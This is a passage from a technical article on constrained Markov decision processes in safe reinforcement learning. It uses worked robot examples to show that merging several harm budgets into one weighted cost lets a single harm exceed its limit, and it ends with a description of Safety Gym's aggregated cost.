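# Separate Cost Budgets or One Aggregated Cost in Constrained Markov Decision Processes

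## What a constrained Markov decision process limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a decision-maker that acts step by step under uncertainty, collects reward, and must keep one or more expected costs below fixed limits. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the classic textbook on the model and was written with engineering problems in mind, such as keeping throughput high while limiting delays and losses. CMDPs have since become the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and must avoid harm as it learns. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls them the field's prevalent formalism.

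In safe reinforcement learning, the costs are harms. A designer can limit each kind of harm separately or add all the harms into a single number and limit that, and these two choices allow different behaviour.

### States, actions, reward and cost

For a robot vacuum cleaner, one cleaning run is an episode. At each step the robot is in some state s (its position, its battery level, the patches of floor still dirty) and takes an action a, such as rolling forward or turning. The next state depends partly on chance, because wheels slip and people move chairs. The process is a Markov process if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

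The cleaner earns a reward r(s, a) of one unit for each square metre it cleans. The first cost, c_1, is one unit for each bump against the furniture, and the second, c_2, is one unit for a fall down the stairs. A bump scuffs a chair leg, while a fall destroys the machine and perhaps hurts someone.

Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward per episode under policy π, and J_i(π) for the expected total of harm i per episode. With K kinds of harm and a budget d_i for each, the CMDP is the problem

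maximise J_R(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, K.

A policy that meets every budget is feasible. Many authors, including Kushwaha and colleagues, also multiply each reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Discounting makes the mathematics of endless tasks easier, but it changes what a budget means. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a fall. Budgets below are undiscounted unless the text says otherwise, so d_i is a number of events per episode.

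The problem as written has separate budgets. For the cleaner they might be J_1 ≤ 5 and J_2 ≤ 0.001, which is to say five bumps per run and one fall per thousand runs. The alternative is an aggregated cost. The designer picks a weight w_i for each harm, the number of cost units that one event adds, and imposes the single constraint

w_1 J_1(π) + … + w_K J_K(π) ≤ D.

When both weights are 1, a fall and a bump use the same amount of D. Some designers instead aggregate with an indicator, which assigns a step a cost of 1 if any harm occurs in it, regardless of the type or number of harms.

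### A budget limits an average

J_i is an expectation, so a budget constrains the average over many episodes and does not limit any single episode. A fall budget of 0.001 permits an average of one fall per thousand runs. A cleaner that uses the whole budget has a 63% chance of at least one fall in its first thousand runs (1 − 0.999^1000), and a manufacturer with a million such machines, each running once a day, should expect a thousand falls a day. The bump budget also constrains only the average, so a policy that hits the furniture fifty times on one run in ten, and never on the other nine, meets it with an average of five bumps per run.

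For a harm that can happen at most once per episode, J_i is the probability that it happens. If the harm can recur, J_i is at least as large as that probability, since an episode with three events counts three times towards J_i but only once towards the probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that control engineers use this inequality because a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to optimise directly. They instead limit the expected number of visits, which is stricter but easier to optimise.

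Wachi and colleagues compare the expected-cost budget with several stricter constraints. One requires the total cost of an episode to stay under its threshold with probability 1, and another requires the same of the cost at every step. Either would rule out the policy with fifty bumps in a bad run. An expected-cost budget prohibits a harm outright only when d_i = 0, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is almost surely zero. Anyone who sets a positive budget for a catastrophe is therefore deciding how often to allow it.

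### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The expected-cost form is popular in large part because it makes a complicated problem linear. The device behind this is the occupancy measure, x(s, a), the expected number of times per episode that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. If each visit to the pair (s, a) adds c_i(s, a) to harm i, then

J_i(π) = Σ x(s, a) c_i(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Reward obeys the same formula with r in place of c_i. The policy enters only through x, and every J_i is linear in x.

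Suppose that once per run the cleaner reaches a door to the landing at the top of the stairs, the only place it can fall. If it enters, it cleans an extra 10 square metres and has a 0.004 probability of falling. A policy that enters with probability q has x(door, enter) = q. Its expected number of falls is 0.004q, and the landing adds 10q to its expected reward, so both are proportional to q.

Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries cannot be negative, and they have to balance: the expected number of visits to a state equals the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals from elsewhere. In symbols, for every state s′,

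Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where μ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. (With discounting, γ multiplies the arrivals.) Any x that passes these tests belongs to a policy, which one recovers by dividing: π(a | s) is x(s, a) over the total for state s. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on how far constraints go beyond ordinary reward, proves for the discounted case that even a policy with a memory of the whole past has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless one. A designer therefore loses nothing by ignoring history.

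What remains is a linear programme, the standard problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The variables are the entries of x. There is one balance row per state, and each budget contributes one more row, Σ x(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ d_i. An aggregated cost replaces the K budget rows with a single weighted sum of them. (Some authors scale x by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to 1. The budgets then need the same factor, which the blog post includes and the linear programme of Kushwaha and colleagues leaves out.)

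Linear programmes of moderate size are quick to solve, and a few extra rows add little time, so there is no computational reason to merge the harms in a small problem with known transition probabilities. The linear structure depends on limiting averages. Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits on the variance of a cost, or on its mean over the worst few per cent of episodes, often break it. A robot with a camera has far too many states to list, so nobody can write out its linear programme, which is why the field turned to learning algorithms.

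Road maintenance was an early application. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, described a model that produced maintenance policies for each mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network. The Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) dates its first use to 1980. A Markov process described how traffic and weather wore the pavement down and how far repairs restored it. A linear programme then minimised cost, subject to the constraint that road condition met what a later account, *20/30 Hindsight*, calls "specified standards". According to Medury and Madanat, in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, the programme used randomised policies to accommodate limits on the budget. Across thousands of similar miles, a 0.3 probability of resurfacing can mean resurfacing three miles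 in ten. According to the developers, the system saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget.

### How much randomness the budgets require

A Markov decision process without budgets always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but one with budgets may not. For example, if the cleaner at the landing door always goes in, it falls an average of 0.004 times per run, four times its budget, and if it never goes in, it gives up all 10 square metres. The best policy is to go in with probability 0.25, which uses the whole budget of 0.001 falls per run and gains an average of 2.5 square metres.

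The number of budgets, K, limits how much randomisation an optimal policy needs. A policy has m randomisations in a state if it gives positive probability to m + 1 actions there, and its total is the sum over all states. For finite problems, Altman's theory shows that if any feasible policy exists, there is an optimal stationary policy (one whose rule does not change over time) with at most K randomisations in total, and therefore with randomisation in at most K states. Guo and Song (2011) restate this result and extend it to continuous time in *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces*. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same bounds for long-run averages, assuming that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

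A linear programme that has an optimal solution has one with no more non-zero entries than rows, and here there is one row per state, plus K more. Every state that the policy visits needs at least one non-zero entry for the action taken there, so at most K entries remain for additional actions. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same count to a different problem with one extra row and finds that at most one state has two actions.

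The bound limits the number of extra actions, not how often the controller tosses the coin. The cleaner has only one extra action, yet it tosses the coin at the door on every run. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* notes that in endless tasks a stationary policy may randomise infinitely often, and shows that there is another optimal policy that stops randomising after some step.

A controller can also randomise once, at the start, and then follow a deterministic policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) show in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* that with K constraints the controller needs to mix at most K + 1 extreme occupancy measures, the corner points of the set of possible x. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a tighter bound for long-run averages: if the constraints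 that bind at the optimum span only r dimensions, r + 1 deterministic policies are enough. Budgets that have slack or duplicate others therefore don't raise the count. Splitting one aggregated budget into five separate ones raises the number of randomisations from one to at most five, which is a small burden in a problem with thousands of states.

Some designers will not want any randomness. According to the 2020 blog post, a system that chooses actions at random is hard to defend when someone asks why it did what it did. But if the policy must take a fixed action in every state, even checking whether it can meet the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. The proof turns a map of N cities into a decision process in which cities are states, roads are actions, and the traveller earns one unit on each departure from the home city. Two constraints,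 one upper and one lower, fix the discounted total at the value it takes if the traveller comes home exactly every N steps. A deterministic policy can meet both only by visiting every city once per tour, and finding such a tour is a well-known hard problem. If randomisation is allowed, the same check is a linear programme again. The cleaner can avoid randomness more easily by entering the landing on every fourth run, which keeps the same average, provided that it remembers which run it is on.

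### Prices and room to spare

A Lagrange multiplier λ_i is the price, in reward per unit of harm i, that the optimisation attaches to budget i. One forms the expression

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) + Σ λ_i (d_i − J_i(π)), with every λ_i ≥ 0,

and looks for the policy that maximises it and the prices that minimise it. For fixed prices this is an ordinary decision problem with the reward r − Σ λ_i c_i, so each unit of harm i costs the agent λ_i. Training algorithms search for the prices by raising λ_i while harm i is over budget and lowering it otherwise.

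At the landing door, another 0.001 of fall budget would let the cleaner enter on a further quarter of its runs and clean 2.5 more square metres. The multiplier on the fall budget is therefore 2.5 / 0.001, or 2,500 square metres per fall. If the bump budget has slack, its multiplier is zero. The designer fixes each weight w_i beforehand, whereas the multipliers come out of the solution. An aggregated cost has only one multiplier λ, so an event of harm i is penalised by λw_i.

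The blog post shows why a single reward with penalties can't replace the budgets, even when the right penalties are known. At a penalty of 2,500, going in is worth 10 − 2,500 × 0.004 = 0, the same as turning away. Every q is then equally good, including q = 1, which uses four times the budget. At a slightly lower penalty the cleaner always goes in, and at a slightly higher one it never does, so no penalty by itself picks out q = 0.25.

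The optimal multipliers can also be unbounded when the budgets leave no room. A policy π′ is strictly feasible if J_i(π′) < d_i for every i, and Slater's condition requires that such a policy exist. *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes* (2019) proves, under some technical assumptions, that if any policy satisfies a condition of this type, then a stationary randomised one does too. Strict feasibility bounds the multipliers. If π′ is at least ξ below every budget, and J_R* is the best reward within the budgets, the optimal multipliers add up to at most (J_R* − J_R(π′)) / ξ. In the cleaner example, the policy that never enters the landing has ample room on bumps and 0.001 of a fall to spare. It cleans 2.5 square metres less than the best policy within the budgets, so the bound is 2,500, which is exactly the multiplier on falls.

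When the fall budget is zero, no policy is strictly feasible, because none can average fewer than zero falls. Every Lagrange multiplier from 2,500 upwards is then optimal, so an algorithm that raises the multiplier whenever it observes a fall can keep raising it without limit.

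## A delivery robot with one budget and with two

The vacuum cleaner's choice at the landing door depended only on its fall budget. To compare separate budgets with an aggregated cost, we need a robot for which two budgets matter at once. The delivery robot below is an invented example, with numbers chosen to be small enough to check by hand.

The robot carries goods across a warehouse and can take any of three routes. Route A follows a wide aisle. Route B is a quicker, narrow aisle where the robot often scuffs the shelving. Route C cuts through a staff work area, where the robot occasionally hits someone.

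| Route | Reward per trip | Scuffs per 1,000 trips | Collisions with people per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide aisle | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| B, narrow aisle | 8 | 200 | 0 |
| C, staff area | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The operator allows 100 scuffs and 0.1 collisions per 1,000 trips, so a batch of 1,000 trips plays the part of an episode. The robot may mix routes, taking A, B and C on fractions a, b and c of its trips. Since a = 1 − b − c, the average reward per trip and the two expected costs are

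J_R = 5 + 3b + 5c,

J_1 = 20 + 180b − 10c (scuffs),

J_2 = 2c (collisions).

### Two separate budgets

With separate budgets the constraints are J_1 ≤ 100 and J_2 ≤ 0.1. Moving trips from A to C raises the reward and slightly lowers the number of scuffs, so only the collision budget limits c, and 2c = 0.1 gives c = 0.05. The scuff budget then becomes 20 + 180b − 0.5 ≤ 100, which gives b = 80.5/180 ≈ 0.447. The remaining fraction of trips, about 0.503, takes route A.

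The best policy is therefore about 50.3% A, 44.7% B and 5% C. Its reward is 5 + 3 × 0.447 + 5 × 0.05 ≈ 6.59 per trip, and it uses up both budgets.

One trip in twenty still goes through the staff area. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) criticises expected-cost constraints for allowing solutions like this, which mix rare dangerous behaviour with frequent overcautious behaviour.

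### One budget and three weights

Suppose that the designer adds the harms together instead. Give each scuff a weight of 1 and each collision a weight of w, and let D be the same weighted sum of the two budgets:

J_1 + w J_2 ≤ 100 + 0.1w.

The weight w means that one collision uses as much of the allowance as w scuffs. If all 1,000 trips go by one route, the aggregated cost is 20 for A, 200 for B and 10 + 2w for C.

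The simplest choice is to count events, with w = 1 and D = 100.1. (An indicator that any harm occurred gives the same totals if no step contains both a scuff and a collision.) Route C, which earns the most, now also has the lowest aggregated cost of the three, at 12 events per 1,000 trips against an allowance of 100.1. The robot therefore takes it on every trip and earns 10 per trip. Two of the 12 events are collisions with people, which is 20 times the collision budget. Switching from A to C also counts as a safety improvement, because ten fewer scuffs outweigh two more collisions.

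A designer who notices this might raise w to 100, so that D = 110 and route C costs 210. Compared with route A, route B adds 3 of reward for 180 of cost, or 0.017 per unit, and route C adds 5 for 190, or 0.026 per unit. The best mix therefore combines only A and C and uses the whole allowance. If c is the fraction of trips on C, then 20 + 190c = 110, so c ≈ 0.474 and the collision rate is about 0.95, more than nine times the budget.

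At w = 1,000, D rises to 200 and the cost of route C rises to 2,010. Route C now adds only 5/1,990 ≈ 0.0025 of reward per unit of cost, which is less than route B adds. Route B costs exactly 200, so the robot uses it for every trip. The robot hits nobody but makes twice as many scuffs as the scuff budget allows.

| Constraint | Best mix | Reward per trip | Scuffs per 1,000 trips | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
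|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 50.3% A, 44.7% B, 5% C | 6.59 | 100 | 0.1 |
| w = 1, D = 100.1 | all C | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| w = 100, D = 110 | 52.6% A, 47.4% C | 7.37 | 15.3 | 0.95 |
| w = 1,000, D = 200 | all B | 8 | 200 | 0 |

The three weights are typical, because at every weight except 155 the robot breaks exactly one of the two budgets. As w rises from 1 towards 155, collisions fall from 2 to about 0.64, still over budget, while scuffs stay well under budget. Just above 155, the robot switches from route C to route B, so collisions drop to zero and scuffs jump to more than 115. At weights above 1,000, the robot takes route C again on some trips, but never often enough to break the collision budget, and scuffs stay above 190. The weight 155 is a special case with its own difficulties.

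### Why the sum permits more

The comparison holds for any number of harms. Suppose that a policy meets every separate budget, J_i ≤ d_i, and that no weight is negative. Multiply each inequality by its weight and add:

Σ w_i J_i ≤ Σ w_i d_i = D.

The policy therefore meets the aggregated constraint too, so the feasible set under that constraint contains every policy that separate budgets permit. It generally contains others as well, because a sum can stay within its limit while one term is over budget and another is under. Route C alone is an example with w = 1.

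The weight w determines how far each harm can exceed its budget. With no scuffs, the delivery robot's constraint would permit 0.1 + 100/w collisions. With no collisions, it would permit 100 + 0.1w scuffs. As a fraction of each budget, the possible overrun is 1,000/w for collisions and w/1,000 for scuffs. The product of these fractions is always 1, so raising the weight reduces the possible collision overrun but increases the possible scuff overrun by the same factor. At w = 1,000, either harm can reach double its budget. At w = 10,000, the collision overrun is at most 10%, but the constraint would permit 1,100 scuffs, eleven times the scuff budget.

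The aggregated constraint has the larger feasible set, so the best reward under it is at least as high as under separate budgets. This is why the rewards of 10, 7.37 and 8 in the table all exceed 6.59, the reward of the policy that meets both budgets. Someone who compared only reward and total cost would rank all three above that policy.

That ranking applies to exact optima, which training may not find. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested both arrangements on CarGoal2, a simulated driving task from the benchmark Safety Gymnasium. The task's single cost adds up penalties for hazards, for touching vases and for the velocity of vases. An agent with one budget of 25 reached a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. An agent with a separate budget of 15 for each component reached a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The second agent's average cost was well within the first agent's budget, so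 the shared budget allowed the better result, but training didn't reach it. This is weak evidence that separate budgets help learning in general, because it covers one setting of the budgets on one task, and the three separate budgets add up to 45 rather than 25. It does show that the extra freedom of a shared budget doesn't always lead to more reward.

### A single constraint that guarantees both budgets

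A designer can also choose D to be smaller than the weighted sum of the budgets. Take w = 1,000 again, but with D = 100:

J_1 + 1,000 J_2 ≤ 100.

Because neither cost can be negative, this guarantees that J_1 ≤ 100 and J_2 ≤ 0.1, so both budgets hold. The best policy mixes A and B. Solving 20 + 180b = 100 gives b ≈ 0.444, for a reward of 5 + 3 × 0.444 ≈ 6.33 per trip. The robot never enters the staff area, so it uses none of the collision budget.

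The loss against 6.59 is about 4%, or 258 units of reward per 1,000 trips. Some operators would accept that loss to have no collisions, but they could get the same policy by setting a separate collision budget to zero. The loss arises because the two budgets allow 100 scuffs and 0.1 collisions together, while the sum allows one or the other. Under the sum, each scuff lowers the permitted collision rate by 0.001, so the rate is 0.04 at 60 scuffs and zero at 100, even though scuffing a shelf doesn't affect the safety of anyone in the staff area.

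Choosing w and D better does not remove the loss. With a single constraint, an optimal policy needs at most one randomisation, so it mixes at most two routes unless several policies tie. Among mixes that meet both budgets, those of A and B earn at most 6.33, and those of A and C earn at most 5.25 because only 5% of the trips may use C. Every mix of B and C exceeds at least one budget. The policy that earns 6.59 needs all three routes, so it can be optimal under a single cost only when policies tie.

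### Trades in both directions

An aggregated constraint links harms that may have no physical connection. Two changes to the warehouse show that this link works in both directions. In both cases, w = 100 and D = 110, the values for which the robot originally had 0.95 collisions per 1,000 trips.

First, the operator fits soft bumpers that prevent every scuff. Routes A and B now have zero cost, so the robot drops A and uses its whole budget on C, including the part scuffs used to take up. Solving 200c = 110 gives c = 0.55, so it takes C on 55% of its trips, and the rate of collisions with people rises to 1.1. With separate budgets, it would still take C on 5% of trips and would take B on the rest, for a reward of 8.1 and an unchanged collision rate of 0.1.

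In the second change, the operator repaints the shelving in a colour that shows every touch, which adds 40 scuffs per 1,000 trips on all three routes. Route A's cost rises to 60 and route C's to 250. Only 50 units of the allowance remain for moving trips from A to C, so c falls to 0.263 and collisions to 0.53. Fewer people get hurt only because the extra scuffs use up allowance that previously permitted collisions, and the collisions would return if the operator restored the old paint. With separate budgets, the extra scuffs would reduce route B's share of trips from 44.7% to 22.5% and leave the collision rate at 0.1.

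In a trained agent too, each allowance can control its own cost separately. In the CarGoal2 experiments, Moghimi and Ávila Pires raised only the allowance for hazards, from 0 to 25. The hazard cost rose from 2.66 to 5.89, while the vase-velocity cost went from 1.67 to 1.52, a change within the margin of error. They did this by giving the agent a running account of each cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning safe policies from recorded data, describes a similar scheme in which the agent's state includes a remaining budget for each harm, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe for every budget. A robot built this way that had used up its collision budget could not offset further collisions by avoiding scuffs.

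### The weights that give the right reward

The best argument for aggregation starts from the assumption that the designer knows the right Lagrange multiplier for each harm and uses these multipliers as weights.

The delivery robot's prices follow from its best policy. It uses all three routes, so at the right prices all three must be equally attractive; otherwise the robot would gain by dropping one. Subtract the price of each route's harms from its reward. Routes A and B are equally attractive if

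5 − 20λ_1 = 8 − 200λ_1,

which gives λ_1 = 1/60. Routes A and C are equally attractive if

5 − 20λ_1 = 10 − 10λ_1 − 2λ_2,

which gives λ_2 = 31/12 ≈ 2.58. The ratio λ_2/λ_1 is 155. With that weight, D = 100 + 155 × 0.1 = 115.5, and the costs of the three routes are 20, 200 and 320. Route B adds 3 of reward for 180 of cost and route C adds 5 for 300, which in both cases is 1/60 per unit. The best reward is 5 + 95.5/60 ≈ 6.59, the same as with separate budgets.

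This agreement holds whenever strong duality does, meaning that the best reward within the budgets, V, equals the maximum over policies of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers λ_i. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for constrained reinforcement learning under Slater's condition, which the delivery robot meets because route A alone leaves room in both budgets. Let V′ be the best reward under the aggregated constraint with w_i = λ_i and D = Σ λ_i d_i. V′ is at least V, because every policy within the separate budgets also meets the aggregated constraint. Any policy that meets the aggregated constraint has Σ λ_i (d_i − J_i) ≥ 0, so its reward is no higher than its Lagrangian, which is at most V by strong duality. Hence V′ = V.

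Aggregation also makes training simpler. Moghimi and Ávila Pires needed a cost predictor, a multiplier and a running total for each harm, but only one of each when they combined the harms into a single cost. If aggregating with the right weights loses no reward, the simpler design looks attractive.

One difficulty is that the designer has to solve the constrained problem to find the right weights. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that suitable penalty coefficients depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance. They also depend on the rewards. If the reward for route B fell from 8 to 7, the right ratio would rise from 155 to 230, although scuffs and collisions would be as harmful as before. A designer who left the weight at 155 would get a mix of A and C with 0.64 collisions.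 The ratio of 155 compares the delivery reward the robot gives up to avoid a collision with the reward it gives up to avoid a scuff, when both budgets are tight. It doesn't measure how much worse it is to hit a person than to mark a shelf.

Judging the weight by intuition is no easier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere. With that penalty, the delivery robot would choose route C, because a thousand trips earn 10,000 less 200 for two collisions, or 9,800, while the other routes earn at most 8,000. If scuffs carry no penalty, the penalty per collision has to exceed 1,000 before route B becomes the better choice.

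### Ties at the right weights

Even the correct weights do not determine the policy. At w = 155, every mix with an aggregated cost of 115.5 earns 6.59. One has 68.2% of trips on A and 31.8% on C, and it causes about 0.64 collisions per 1,000 trips, more than six times the collision budget. Another has 46.9% on A and 53.1% on B, and it causes no collisions but 115.5 scuffs, which exceeds the scuff budget. The only tied policy that meets both budgets is the mix of three routes with exactly 100 scuffs and 0.1 collisions. Any tied policy with fewer scuffs has more collisions, and vice versa.

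Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, but other policies may maximise it too, as happened with the vacuum cleaner at the landing door. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. At the optimal multipliers all three places are worth the same, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian. The delivery robot has the same problem, because at λ_1 = 1/60 and λ_2 = 31/12 each route is worth 5 − 20/60 ≈ 4.67 once the weighted harms are subtracted. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends zero duality gap to a class of problems with deterministic policies and gives the same warning about recovering a policy from the optimal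 multipliers.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent works. The agent learns in advance how to act for every combination of multipliers and switches behaviour as they change. They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1 and that the reward comes close to the best possible, provided that a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded and estimates are unbiased. For the delivery robot, a stretch on route C would raise the collision multiplier until route B had a higher reward after penalties, and a stretch on B would raise the scuff multiplier until route A did. Over many trips, the share of trips on each route would approach that of the best policy.

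This works because each harm has its own running price. If the robot used the same method with the aggregated cost at w = 155, it would have only one price, λ. After subtracting harms, routes A, B and C would be worth 5 − 20λ, 8 − 200λ and 10 − 320λ. Route C is best when λ is below 1/60 and route A is best when it is above, while route B is never the only best route. The robot would alternate between A and C until its average cost settled at 115.5, with about 0.64 collisions with people per 1,000 trips. That is the most collisions of any of the tied policies and more than six times what the operator allowed, even though the designer used the perfect weight and the algorithm met its constraint.

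### Surrogate constraints in operations research

Operations researchers have studied weighted sums of constraints, called surrogate constraints, since the 1960s. In *Tutorial on Surrogate Constraint Approaches for Optimization in Graphs*, Glover (2003) says he introduced them in his 1965 work on integer programming, the optimisation of quantities that must be whole numbers. His later paper *Surrogate Constraints* defined a surrogate constraint as an inequality that is implied by the original constraints and captures information none of them gives individually. Greenberg and Pierskalla developed the theory further in *Surrogate Mathematical Programming* (1970) and described the problem with the merged constraint as "a lesser constrained problem".

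That phrase matches the comparison of feasible sets above, which later work states formally. A relaxation is a problem made easier by admitting more solutions. In *On Generalized Surrogate Duality in Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming*, Müller, Muñoz and colleagues (2019) define the surrogate relaxation as the original problem with its constraints replaced by a non-negative weighted sum of them, and note that its feasible set contains the original one for every choice of weights. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) lists the surrogate relaxation next to Lagrangian relaxation, in which the weighted constraints move into the objective and no longer limit the solution directly.

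Researchers in this field use the sum to obtain a bound. A relaxation admits more solutions, so its best value is at least as good as that of the real problem. For the delivery robot, the weights 1, 100 and 1,000 give upper bounds of 10, 7.37 and 8 on the reward per trip of any policy within both budgets. A researcher would then look for the weight with the lowest bound, which is 6.59 at w = 155. Greenberg and Pierskalla showed that the best surrogate bound is never worse than the best Lagrangian one. Müller and colleagues give a small non-convex minimisation problem with a true optimum of −0.37, for which the best surrogate bound is −0.38 and the best Lagrangian bound is −0.78. In *Surrogate Constraint Duality in Mathematical Programming* (1975), Glover worked out when and by how much the surrogate bound improves on the Lagrangian one. A constrained Markov decision process that meets Slater's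 condition has no duality gap, so the surrogate bound has no advantage there.

The solution of the relaxation needs a further check before anyone uses it. Glover's teaching notes, *Optimization and Surrogate Constraints*, have students test whether each solution is feasible for the original problem and, if it isn't, raise the weights on the constraints it violates. Raising w from 1 to 100 and then to 1,000 followed that rule, because the robot broke the collision budget at both lower weights. At w = 1,000 it broke the scuff budget instead, so the next step would be to lower w. The search closes in on w = 155 and ends in the tie. A designer who trains a robot on an aggregated cost and deploys it without counting each harm separately has skipped the check and is treating the solution of the relaxation as a solution of the original problem.

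The notes also suggest putting the constraints on a common scale before adding them, for example by dividing each by its limit. For the delivery robot this gives J_1/100 + J_2/0.1 ≤ 2, which is equivalent to the constraint with w = 1,000 and D = 200. Scaling by the budgets is a sensible default when nobody knows the right weights, but here it leads to twice the permitted number of scuffs. Replacing the 2 on the right-hand side with 1 gives the tight constraint, which guarantees that both budgets are met but reduces the reward by 4%.

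### When one cost is enough

A single cost is the better model when the harms have a real common unit and the operator cares only about the total. In a variant of the example, nobody works in area C, and the robot instead damages 2 parcels there per 1,000 trips. A scuff costs $5 to repair and a parcel costs $50. If all trips go by route C, the repair bill is 10 × 5 + 2 × 50 = $150 per 1,000 trips, and the reward is 10 per trip. With separate budgets of 100 scuffs and 0.1 parcels, the reward would fall to 6.59 and the bill would more than triple, to 100 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = $505. Here the owner wants the robot to accept more damaged parcels in exchange for fewer scuffs, and the weights come from invoices rather than from the optimisation.

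The case for measuring both harms in money weakens when the people harmed don't hold the budget. An insurer may put a figure on an injury, but the injured worker receives nothing from the savings on paint. An operator may accept that figure as a forecast of claims and still refuse to let the robot cause more injuries to save on paint.

The designer can combine some harms under one budget and keep others separate. According to a review by Müller and colleagues, Glover proposed merging only some of the constraints and enforcing the rest individually, and Greenberg and Pierskalla considered several sums over separate groups. In the warehouse, scuffs and damaged parcels could share a repair budget in dollars, and collisions with people could have their own budget. Someone still has to decide which harms the operator would trade for one another, but that is easier than deciding how many scuffs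 equal one collision.

One cost can also suffice when harms rise and fall together. Suppose that J_2 = kJ_1 under every policy. The two budgets then reduce to a single limit on J_1, the lower of d_1 and d_2/k. An aggregated constraint with D = Σ w_i d_i limits J_1 to a weighted average of those two numbers, so it is too loose unless they are equal. For example, suppose the robot cracks one bumper for every 50 scuffs, and the budgets are 100 scuffs and 1 bumper. The bumper budget limits the robot to 50 scuffs. With equal weights and D = 101, the aggregated constraint permits about 99 scuffs and nearly two bumpers. Setting D = 51 lowers the limit to 50 scuffs and one bumper, the same as under the separate budgets.

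The proportion has to hold for every policy the robot might learn, not only those the operator has observed. An operator who had seen the robot use only routes A and B would have recorded up to 200 scuffs per 1,000 trips and no collisions. From those records, the operator would have no reason to suspect that the route with the fewest scuffs is the one where people get hit.

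## Safety Gym, a benchmark that scores every harm with one cost

Researchers routinely test learning algorithms with a single cost that combines all harms. Much of this practice goes back to Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) presented it in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, where they also proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard way to state safety requirements.

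### Robots, tasks and unsafe elements

Each environment places one of three robots in a cluttered arena. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. The three tasks are moving to a series of goals (Goal), pressing whichever button is highlighted (Button), and pushing a box to a series of goals (Push). The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe path.

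Five kinds of element can make the arena unsafe. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. Vases are small, fragile blocks that it should not touch or move, and pillars are fixed obstacles that it should not touch. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button counts as unsafe. Gremlins are moving objects that the robot has to keep away from.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and serves for debugging. That leaves 18 environments for constrained learning, in which the following kinds of harm carry a cost:

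| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hazards | hazards, vases |
| Button | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | the same three, with more hazards and gremlins |
| Push | hazards | hazards, pillars |

Six of the 18 environments therefore have only one kind of harm, and the other 12 have two or three. The single-harm environments also contain an object that doesn't count toward the cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page for a later version of the suite, level 1 of the Goal task has eight hazards and one vase, and hitting the vase adds no cost.

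### How the benchmark merges the costs

At every step, the simulator returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element the user has chosen to constrain. By default, this cost is 1 if the robot does the unsafe thing in that step and 0 otherwise. Some elements have more than one cost. The source code of ALF, a software library with a wrapper for Safety Gym, lists three for vases, covering contact, displacement and velocity. The simulator also returns an aggregate cost, which can be either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator that any of them was above zero.

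For their experiments, Ray and colleagues used the indicator. If c_t is its value at step t and r_t is the reward, the agent's problem is to

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ 25.

Episodes last 1,000 steps, and neither sum is discounted, so the limit allows an average of 2.5% of steps to be unsafe.

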